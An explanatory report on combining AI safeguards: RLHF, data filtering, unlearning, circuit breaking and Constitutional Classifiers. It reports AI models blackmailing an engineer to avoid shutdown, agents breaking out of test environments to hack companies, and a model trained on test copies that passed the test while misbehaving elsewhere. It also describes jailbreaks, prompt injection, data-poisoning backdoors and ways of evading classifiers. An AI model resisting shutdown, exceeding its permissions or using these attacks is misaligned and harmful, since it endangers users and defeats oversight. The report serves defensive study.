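# Combining Safety Measures for Generative AI: Algorithm Changes, Parameter Controls and External Audits

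## What a deployed generative model is and what can go wrong with it

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images or audio and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples, and companies also build generative models into search engines, programming tools and customer service. Developers use several safeguards at once, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. They adjust the model's training, filter requests and replies, restrict the settings under which the model runs, guard the files that contain it, monitor how customers use it and sometimes let outsiders audit their work. Each safeguard fails under some conditions, which is the usual reason for combining them.

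### The model and the service around it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is a finished product that combines one or more models with other software. The report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Some safeguards change the model itself, while others change only the software around it and so don't restrict someone who obtains the model alone.

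The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training that changes the weights, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Much of a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from this stage. The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer issues an update.

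### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The service places the question after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions (answer questions about household goods, keep it short, give no medical advice), and adds the earlier conversation and any web pages or documents it has fetched. Software splits all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as one long sequence. Special markers show which part came from the developer and which from the customer. Training teaches the model to give the developer's part priority, but does not guarantee that it will.

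Many services check a request before the model answers it. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as allowed and harmful, scores the text, and the service can refuse the request at that point. The rug question passes this check and goes on to the model.

The network now calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "Blot the stain with a clean", the token "cloth" might get 70%, "towel" 20%, and thousands of others the rest. A small separate routine then picks one. It can always take the most likely token or draw at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The service adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until an end marker comes up. A 200-word reply takes 200 to 300 rounds.

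Newer systems lengthen this loop. A reasoning system generates intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its reply. In an AI agent, developers connect the model to tools, so that some of its output becomes commands to open a page, run a program or send an email, and the results go back into the sequence. An agent's mistake can therefore delete a file, not just put a bad sentence on a screen as a chatbot's would.

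Before the customer sees the reply, another classifier may check it, and the service may keep a log. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the safety report, lists five places where a developer can monitor this process: the hardware, the inputs, the network's internal computations, the chain of thought and the outputs.

### Two meanings of "parameters"

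Engineers use the word "parameters" for two things. In the glossary of the 2026 safety report, it means the numbers that a model learns in training, chiefly its weights. Large models have billions of them, and every customer of a given model normally gets the same ones. In the documentation of a programming interface, "parameters" often means generation settings, such as temperature or maximum reply length, which someone chooses when running the model. There are only a few of these settings, they can differ from one request to the next, and changing them does not change the weights.

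Developers can control a model's weights by training them and deciding who may copy or alter them. They can also fix the generation settings or limit the range open to customers, but only while the model runs on machines that the developer or a cooperating company operates. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it also chooses the settings. Training can change the knowledge stored in the network, whereas lowering the temperature only makes unlikely continuations rarer.

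### Misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering

In deliberate misuse, a user who wants to do harm gets effective help from the model. Bengio and colleagues document misuse for scams, fraud, blackmail and malicious code. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Misuse is hard to block without also blocking legitimate use, because the same answer can serve both. For example, an account of the weak points in a country's biodefense plans is useful both to the officials who must fix them and to an attacker.

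Models can behave in unintended ways without anyone meaning harm. They state falsehoods as fact and flatter users. The 2026 safety report gives the example of a model that praises a user's haiku and overlooks its faulty syllable count. Cases involving agents have been much more serious. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. That company was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a British parliamentary inquiry, includes such breakouts among the incidents that have damaged public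 trust in AI. A filter on customers' requests would not have helped, because both companies' agents were running inside the developers' own environments.

Theft and tampering target the model itself. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without the service around it and could remove its trained refusals. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A rival can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to copy abilities without taking the weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make such copying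 cheaper.

Tampering means secretly interfering with a model's development to influence how it later behaves. According to the 2025 update, research has shown that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model produce unwanted outputs in response to specific prompts.

These harms overlap, since someone who steals a model may well want to misuse it. Distinguishing them is still useful because each safeguard addresses only some of them. For example, training a model to refuse requests does not prevent its theft, and securing the data centre does not make the model's statements more accurate. The safety report also covers systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, for which it expects layered safeguards to matter less.

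### Terms for attacks and errors

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. In a mild case, a pupil disguises a request for an essay and gets a tutoring model to write it, although the developer trained the model not to write pupils' homework.

Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material that a model reads to make it act against its user or developer. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page that contains an invisible instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain olive oil, and the summary recommends it. The user has no part in the attack and may never notice it. The attack is possible because the model receives the page and the user's request in the same sequence of tokens. Usage of the term varies, and the 2025 update applies it to inputs designed to get around safeguards in general, including jailbreaks.

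The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack gets past the safeguards. Suppose a tester tries to get the tutoring model to write essays on ten topics, with four attempts at each. If six of the 40 attempts work, spread across five topics, the rate is 15% by attempts and 50% by topics. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released in 2024 and 2025. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would work only about 7% of the time, so a low rate per attempt gives little protection where attackers can keep trying. The reported figure is for models that developers have since replaced.

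A false refusal is the opposite error, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. For example, a filter might block a gardener's question about how to kill weeds because it contains the word "kill". A service that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also refuse every harmless request, so the attack success rate and the false refusal rate each mean little without the other.

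### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. The principle is older than AI and is standard in nuclear engineering. In a typical reactor, the fuel is sealed in metal cladding inside a steel vessel, which sits inside a containment building. Operators also monitor the reactor and have emergency plans in case these barriers fail.

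The standard picture of layered protection comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error and accidents. In his Swiss cheese model, each protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this model to AI safety and contrast it with what they call the unitary model, the search for one extremely dependable technique. They see the field moving towards defence in depth, and note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both invoke it when describing their own approach. Bengio and colleagues compare layered safety measures to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each let some infections through but together cut the risk substantially.

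The picture does not show how often the holes coincide. Safeguards can have correlated failures, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and how much a second safeguard adds depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. The picture also comes from the study of accidents, where holes line up by bad luck, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for places where they line up. The 2025 update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several layers of safeguards.

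### Where each measure acts

Bengio and colleagues draw their slices in the order a threat would reach them, from model training to the society that uses the model. The table follows their four stages, with examples from both the update and the full report. Their diagram leaves out generation settings, which belong under deployment.

| Stage | Examples of measures | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
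| Training | Removing harmful material from the data; rewarding safe answers; training against known attacks | The developer |
| Deployment | Filters on inputs and outputs; limits on an agent's tools; human approval of actions; generation settings | The developer, or a company that builds on its model |
| Monitoring after release | Watermarks that identify AI-made content; tracing which model caused an incident | Developers, hosting platforms, researchers |
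| Resilience of society | Screening of DNA orders; offline backups; education about AI-made media | Governments, companies, schools, laboratories |

The boundaries between the rows are loose. A developer who reviews conversations for signs of misuse is monitoring a live service, and that work could go in either of the middle rows. Protecting the weights applies to every row, since someone could steal them at any time after training.

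Other maps include assessment, which the four slices lack. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, covers training-data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international list of research priorities, gives risk assessment its own chapter alongside development, control and societal resilience. Evaluations and external audits, in which an independent party checks a developer's claims against stated standards, are ways to find out how large the holes in the other slices are, but they do not themselves block harmful replies.

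### The claim that no single technique is enough

Defence in depth rests on the claim that no single technique makes an AI system safe. Dung and Mai defend a version of this claim, arguing that no one technique guarantees enough safety, particularly against catastrophes, where the required level is extreme. Part of their evidence is that jailbreaks still work despite massive efforts to stop them, and that in one experiment several standard training methods together failed to remove a planted "backdoor", a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They also argue that every technique depends on people who write code and on devices that can malfunction, so none can be arbitrarily reliable.

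These arguments support different conclusions. The record covers only the methods researchers have tried so far, and a better method could overturn it. The argument from fallible people and devices also applies to future methods, but it rules out only perfection, and an imperfect technique could still be reliable enough. How reliable a technique must be is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The standard also depends on the use, since one that is reasonable for a recipe chatbot would be reckless for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

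The claim also needs a condition about usefulness, because never running a model is a single measure that makes it safe. Dung and Mai discuss a less extreme case, a rule to build only systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule because it would sacrifice so many benefits. A single technique would have to keep harm below an agreed level, both in ordinary use and under attack, and leave a system that people still want to run.

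## Changing the training and the training data

Training is the earliest point at which a developer can make a model safer, and its effects stay in the weights wherever the model runs. Developers can change how the model tends to respond, for instance by rewarding refusals of harmful requests, but the model still contains the information it was trained to withhold, and the right prompt may bring it out. They can also leave dangerous documents out of the training data. The model then cannot reveal what it never learned, but it can often use the same information when a user supplies it.

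### From human ratings to refusals

A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given. If asked how to break into someone's car, it may produce instructions, another question or a page of a crime novel, because all of these follow such questions somewhere in its training data. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. They then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

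In the first step of RLHF, the model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. For the car question, one reply might explain how to force the lock, and the other might decline and suggest a locksmith if the car is the user's own. A rater who follows the developer's guidelines picks the second reply.

The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, the reward. Training adjusts this network until the difference between two replies' rewards predicts which one raters choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is one point higher, it is 73%. The reward model then replaces the raters, because the next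 stage needs far more ratings than people could supply.

In that stage, the language model writes replies to a large number of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of each reply. It then changes the weights so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. After many rounds, the model is likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in training.

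The update tries to maximise the following quantity:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a reply to it. The model in training is π, which gives each reply a probability π(y|x), and π₀ is the starting model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The reward is r(x, y), and E is the average over the prompts and the replies that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the same prompts and replies, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly drift is penalized.

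The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters saw. Without the penalty, the update can push the language model towards strange replies that score well but that no rater would pick, such as the same elaborate apology for every prompt.

For any one prompt, the exact solution to this objective is the π that gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and the reward for refusing is two points higher. The solution refuses 65% of the time with β = 1, 93% with β = 0.5, and about 99.98% with β = 0.2. The probability of complying shrinks but never reaches zero. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example illustrates why RLHF makes a harmful reply rare without removing the model's ability to produce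 it. A prompt unlike any in training can make that reply likely again.

Dung and Mai say RLHF is popular partly because its cost is moderate and developers can combine it with other kinds of fine-tuning. It also makes a raw model much easier to use. They point out that it assumes raters can recognise a good reply and that the reward model represents their preferences accurately. Neither assumption always holds. Bengio and colleagues describe human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. A rater who cannot check a computer program may reward one that merely looks correct, and a rater who likes being agreed with will teach the model to flatter. Flawed feedback can also cause false refusals. If raters mark down every risky answer and rarely see a needless refusal, the model may learn to turn away a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is dangerous. In 2025, researchers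 worked on detecting misleading patterns in the ratings and on tools that help raters find errors.

### Feedback from an AI with written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does much of the rating. People first write a set of principles, often called a constitution. An evaluator model then receives a principle, a prompt and two replies, and selects the reply that fits the principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, as with human choices, and the update works as before. In some versions, the model being trained also criticises its own replies and rewrites them to fit a principle, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten text.

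This is cheaper than hiring raters, and it can cover more data and harder tasks. It also makes the rules easier to inspect and revise, because they are written down instead of being spread over thousands of individual judgments. But it makes training depend on the evaluator, and any mistake the evaluator makes about a principle recurs across the whole training set. Dung and Mai note that the method has worked even when the evaluator and the model in training came from the same starting model. However, two models with a common origin may well share blind spots.

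### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Ratings and principles both have to work in situations that the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which they failed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In fictional scenarios from 2025, models from several developers, including Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's behavior mostly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They conclude that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on expectations from pre-training, including those from science fiction about AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

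Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The most obvious dataset had about 10,000 transcripts of an AI that faces a similar temptation and resists it. For another, they had the model write its responses under extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instructions before training. The AI also resists in these transcripts, but discusses the ethics more. In the last dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

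| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and discusses its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in all of these transcripts, so good behaviour alone cannot explain the drop from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing admirable reasons works better than showing only the right action. That seems plausible, but the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions also told the model to respect established rules and be open about its uncertainty, which probably changed more in the responses than their explanations. The quality of the text also mattered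 a lot. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%.

The researchers also used Anthropic's existing reward model to select transcripts of an AI resisting temptation, but training on these transcripts worked even less well than the version that reached 15%. They believe the reward model, much like Claude at the time, was a poor guide to proper behaviour in this setting.

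Training on close copies of the test scenarios reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. A developer who trains on a test may therefore stop detecting a problem that still exists. The advice dataset looks better in this respect because it resembles the test much less and also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

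### How far the lessons carry

Kutasov and colleagues also had success without example conversations, by training models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Although the stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly trained models on documents about a written specification before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents had discussed different specifications.

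OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a negative result in March 2026. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on as many documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

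On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. In more varied chat tests, the two versions trained with extra documents mostly scored about the same, although the one with good examples scored better on blackmail. The one with bad examples scored better on concern for people's long-term well-being, and the researchers could not explain why. In tests of agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

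The two groups trained their models differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues used different documents from OpenAI's and followed them with fine-tuning on conversations and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI left out safety training to see what the documents did by themselves. Documents may help mainly when later training builds on them, but this is a guess, because neither group compared the two approaches on the same model.

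Others at Anthropic have been more cautious than Kutasov and colleagues. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that carried over best. They also don't claim to have ruled out scenarios in which Claude would still do serious harm.

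The breakouts of summer 2026 support the cautious view. By May, Anthropic had applied the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins by Claude models during security tests, and another incident at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security. It also points to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards against hacking, so a customer's version might have stopped earlier, but whatever good judgment the models had learned in training did not stop them.

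### Training against known attacks

Adversarial training repeatedly finds a model's failures and trains the model to correct them. Testers, or another model, look for inputs that make the model do what it should refuse. The developer pairs each successful input with the response the model should have given and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. Mixing in harmless requests that look similar helps, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything of that kind. The testers then attack the updated model, preferably with some methods not used in training, and any inputs that still succeed go into the next round.

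For example, a developer may want a tutoring model not to write pupils' homework. Testers discover that it will write a history essay if the pupil asks for it as a speech by a character in a play. After a round of training, the model declines such requests but still helps a drama class with real speeches. Then someone asks for the essay in Welsh, and the model writes it. Testing and retraining have closed one gap and exposed another, and there is no obvious point at which the developer can be sure that none remain.

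Developers have started to automate this kind of work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten types of failure, including breaching people's privacy. For each type, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. Scores on the target benchmarks improved for all ten without loss of general ability. This could make the loop much faster, but a model can still score better on the targeted test while behaving badly elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

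The finding that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time comes from a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. It covers attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, made shortly after each release. Bengio and colleagues note in their November 2025 update that success rates fell slightly over that period.

Lowering the success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The ten-attempt figure implies that p is about 7%. If a developer halves p, the chance of a success within ten attempts falls to roughly 30%, but within 20 attempts it is still about one half. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which the formula does not account for. Adversarial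 training is therefore most useful alongside a measure that limits the number of attempts.

The loop also misses failures that testers never trigger. In the backdoor experiment that Dung and Mai discuss, adversarial training, RLHF and fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest replies all failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Testers who do not know a backdoor's trigger see a well-behaved model, so they have no failures to train on.

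### Removing knowledge before or after training

All the methods so far leave the model's knowledge in place. For a few subjects, such as biological weapons, a developer might prefer that the model not have the knowledge at all. Data filtering removes the relevant documents before pre-training. Unlearning suppresses what a trained model has already learned, through further training or direct changes to parts of the network.

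Unlearning is much more convenient because a developer can apply it to an existing model and correct a mistake without repeating the pre-training. But it tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stayed in the network, so a little more fine-tuning could revive them. Unlearning methods can also damage unrelated abilities, and it is hard to test whether they have worked.

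Filtering will miss some harmful documents, because a modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming skill, which helps with both legitimate work and cyberattacks. Filtering out everything useful to a hacker would leave the model poor at helping with ordinary programming.

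### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested filtering by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. One trained on the complete data and others on filtered versions. The researchers wanted the filtered models to lack "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but come from areas of biology relevant to weapons.

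Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training set without further review. The rest go to a classifier, which the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell proxy knowledge from ordinary biology and other text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, or 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used the classifier for the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents dropped in that phase to about 5%.

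The standard test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a stricter format that scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

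The most striking result was the filtered models' resistance to later tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

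O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since the test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. It is not known how much effort a dataset on truly dangerous subjects would take.

Filtering is much less effective when the prompt contains the information. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well when they were given the relevant abstract with the question. An agent that can search the web might fill gaps in its knowledge the same way. O'Brien and colleagues add that in such cases the model may offer limited extra help, because a person could use the same search tool. They also see a possible benefit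 for commercial services, which could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes a related method that keeps knowledge with both good and harmful uses but confines it to particular modules of the model, which can then be switched on or off. This would suit a company that serves both vaccine researchers and the general public. It offers less protection for a model whose weights anyone can download, if the download includes the sensitive modules.

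O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering does not seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes less resistant to attacks than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a bad request, requires no precise knowledge, and a model may need to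 see such behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

The experiment is limited by its models, which are small, had no training as chatbots and perform worse than other open-weight models of their size. A much more capable model might reconstruct some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains, and an experiment at this scale cannot settle whether it would. The tests also cover only factual knowledge, and a person would need more than that to do harm.

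### Circuit breaking as a second layer

Circuit breaking could cover the case where the prompt supplies the information. Each layer of a network represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers can use. Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts these representations when the content is harmful.

For harmless text, the training keeps the network's activations after the change, h, close to the original activations, h₀. For harmful text, it pushes h towards a right angle to h₀, if the two are pictured as arrows, so that h retains as little as possible of what h₀ represented. Because the method acts on how the network processes the subject internally, it does not depend on recognising the wording of a particular jailbreak.

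O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering and combined the two, with these results:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection | Strong protection |
| Passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Long fine-tuning on the missing subjects | Largely protects | Fails much earlier | About as good as filtering, perhaps slightly better |
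| Fine-tuning plus a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Circuit breaking by itself is fragile, and even fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly made it ineffective. However, it helps in the case shown in the second row, where filtering does not. Combining the two also worked better against attacks that interfere directly with the activations. As the last row shows, an attacker who can both alter the weights and supply the information gets past all the defences in the experiment, including an extended form of circuit breaking that trains the model against interference with its activations.

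### Poisoned training data

Filtering protects against harmful knowledge that is in the data by accident, but someone may also put documents there on purpose. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker publishes or inserts text that pairs a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with an unwanted output. A model that trains on enough of this text learns to produce that output when the trigger appears in a prompt, and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker can plant this backdoor without access to the model.

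Poisoning a model can take only a small amount of text, and some of the research that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that such attacks need few resources regardless of the model's size. In some cases 250 malicious documents can be enough, which would be one in two million in a training set of 500 million. If the number needed stays roughly constant as training sets grow, an attacker does not have to add more. Bengio and colleagues take this as evidence that the resources needed to get around safeguards are falling relative to those needed to build them.

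A filter for dangerous biology would do little against poisoned documents, which need not mention any dangerous subject. Developers can look for repeated phrases or suspicious sources and test the model for unusual behaviour, but they must do so without knowing the trigger.

Some harmful behaviour may not even require harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues mention models that learned to write insecure computer code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* reports a stronger case, in which experimenters fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, released that year. The experimenters chose the fine-tuning data, which is easier than inserting documents into someone else's pre-training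 set, but a reviewer who searched that data for malevolent goals would have found none to remove.

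## Filters and permission rules around the model

Training makes harmful replies rare, but an unusual prompt can still trigger one. Developers therefore add separate programs that check what users send, what the model writes and what an AI agent is about to do. Some are classifiers trained on examples, and others apply fixed rules, such as a list of folders an agent may not open. Neither kind alters the model's weights, so developers can change these programs without retraining the model.

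### Where a filter can sit

An input filter can block a plainly harmful request before the model runs, but it can't check what the reply would contain. An output filter checks the reply itself. Most chat services show a reply while the model is still generating it, so the output filter has to score the unfinished text repeatedly and stop the stream once the score passes a threshold. The user may already have read part of the reply by then.

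A filter can also work inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of the text. It needs very little extra computation because the model calculates these numbers anyway. Only someone who runs the model can access them, so a company that uses a model through an API normally cannot add its own probe.

Agents need further checks. One filter can examine each command an agent proposes before the command runs, and another can look for prompt injections in the web pages and files the agent reads.

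A service can send requests that a filter flags to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, launched that June, does this with certain requests about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation. A student whose harmless question sets off the filter then gets a weaker answer instead of none.

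### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, which are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first version.

Building the classifier starts with a written constitution, separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave. One part lists harmful content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and the other lists harmless content from the same field, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the harmless part, the classifier would tend to block the whole subject.

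A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak styles. For example, the rule that allows questions about household chemicals might lead to a question about why vinegar fizzes with baking soda, then a version in Portuguese and another set in a role-play. All three are labelled "harmless", so the classifier is less likely to treat Portuguese or role-play as a sign of danger. Another round of automated red-teaming adds new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless text.

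Finally, the developer fine-tunes language models on this collection. The input classifier classifies the whole request once. The output classifier estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Other teams have adopted this approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier whose constitution lists, for each kind of harm, the legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism and support for victims. The developers fix the constitution before generating any examples.

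### The version of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a trick that works once is much less useful.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system, with rewards of up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten harmful questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software error outside the classifier let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

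The prototype refused far too many requests for public use, so the team trained an improved version and tested it automatically. This version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts withheld from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone and raised the share of refused requests in Claude.ai's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were therefore on the prototype, not on the version with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bounty programme for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

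### What the version of January 2026 changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses of the older design. Attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it through a long, harmless-looking text. They could also get the model to disguise its reply, so that the output classifier could not recognise it as harmful without seeing the request. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

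The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities in human red-teaming but used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

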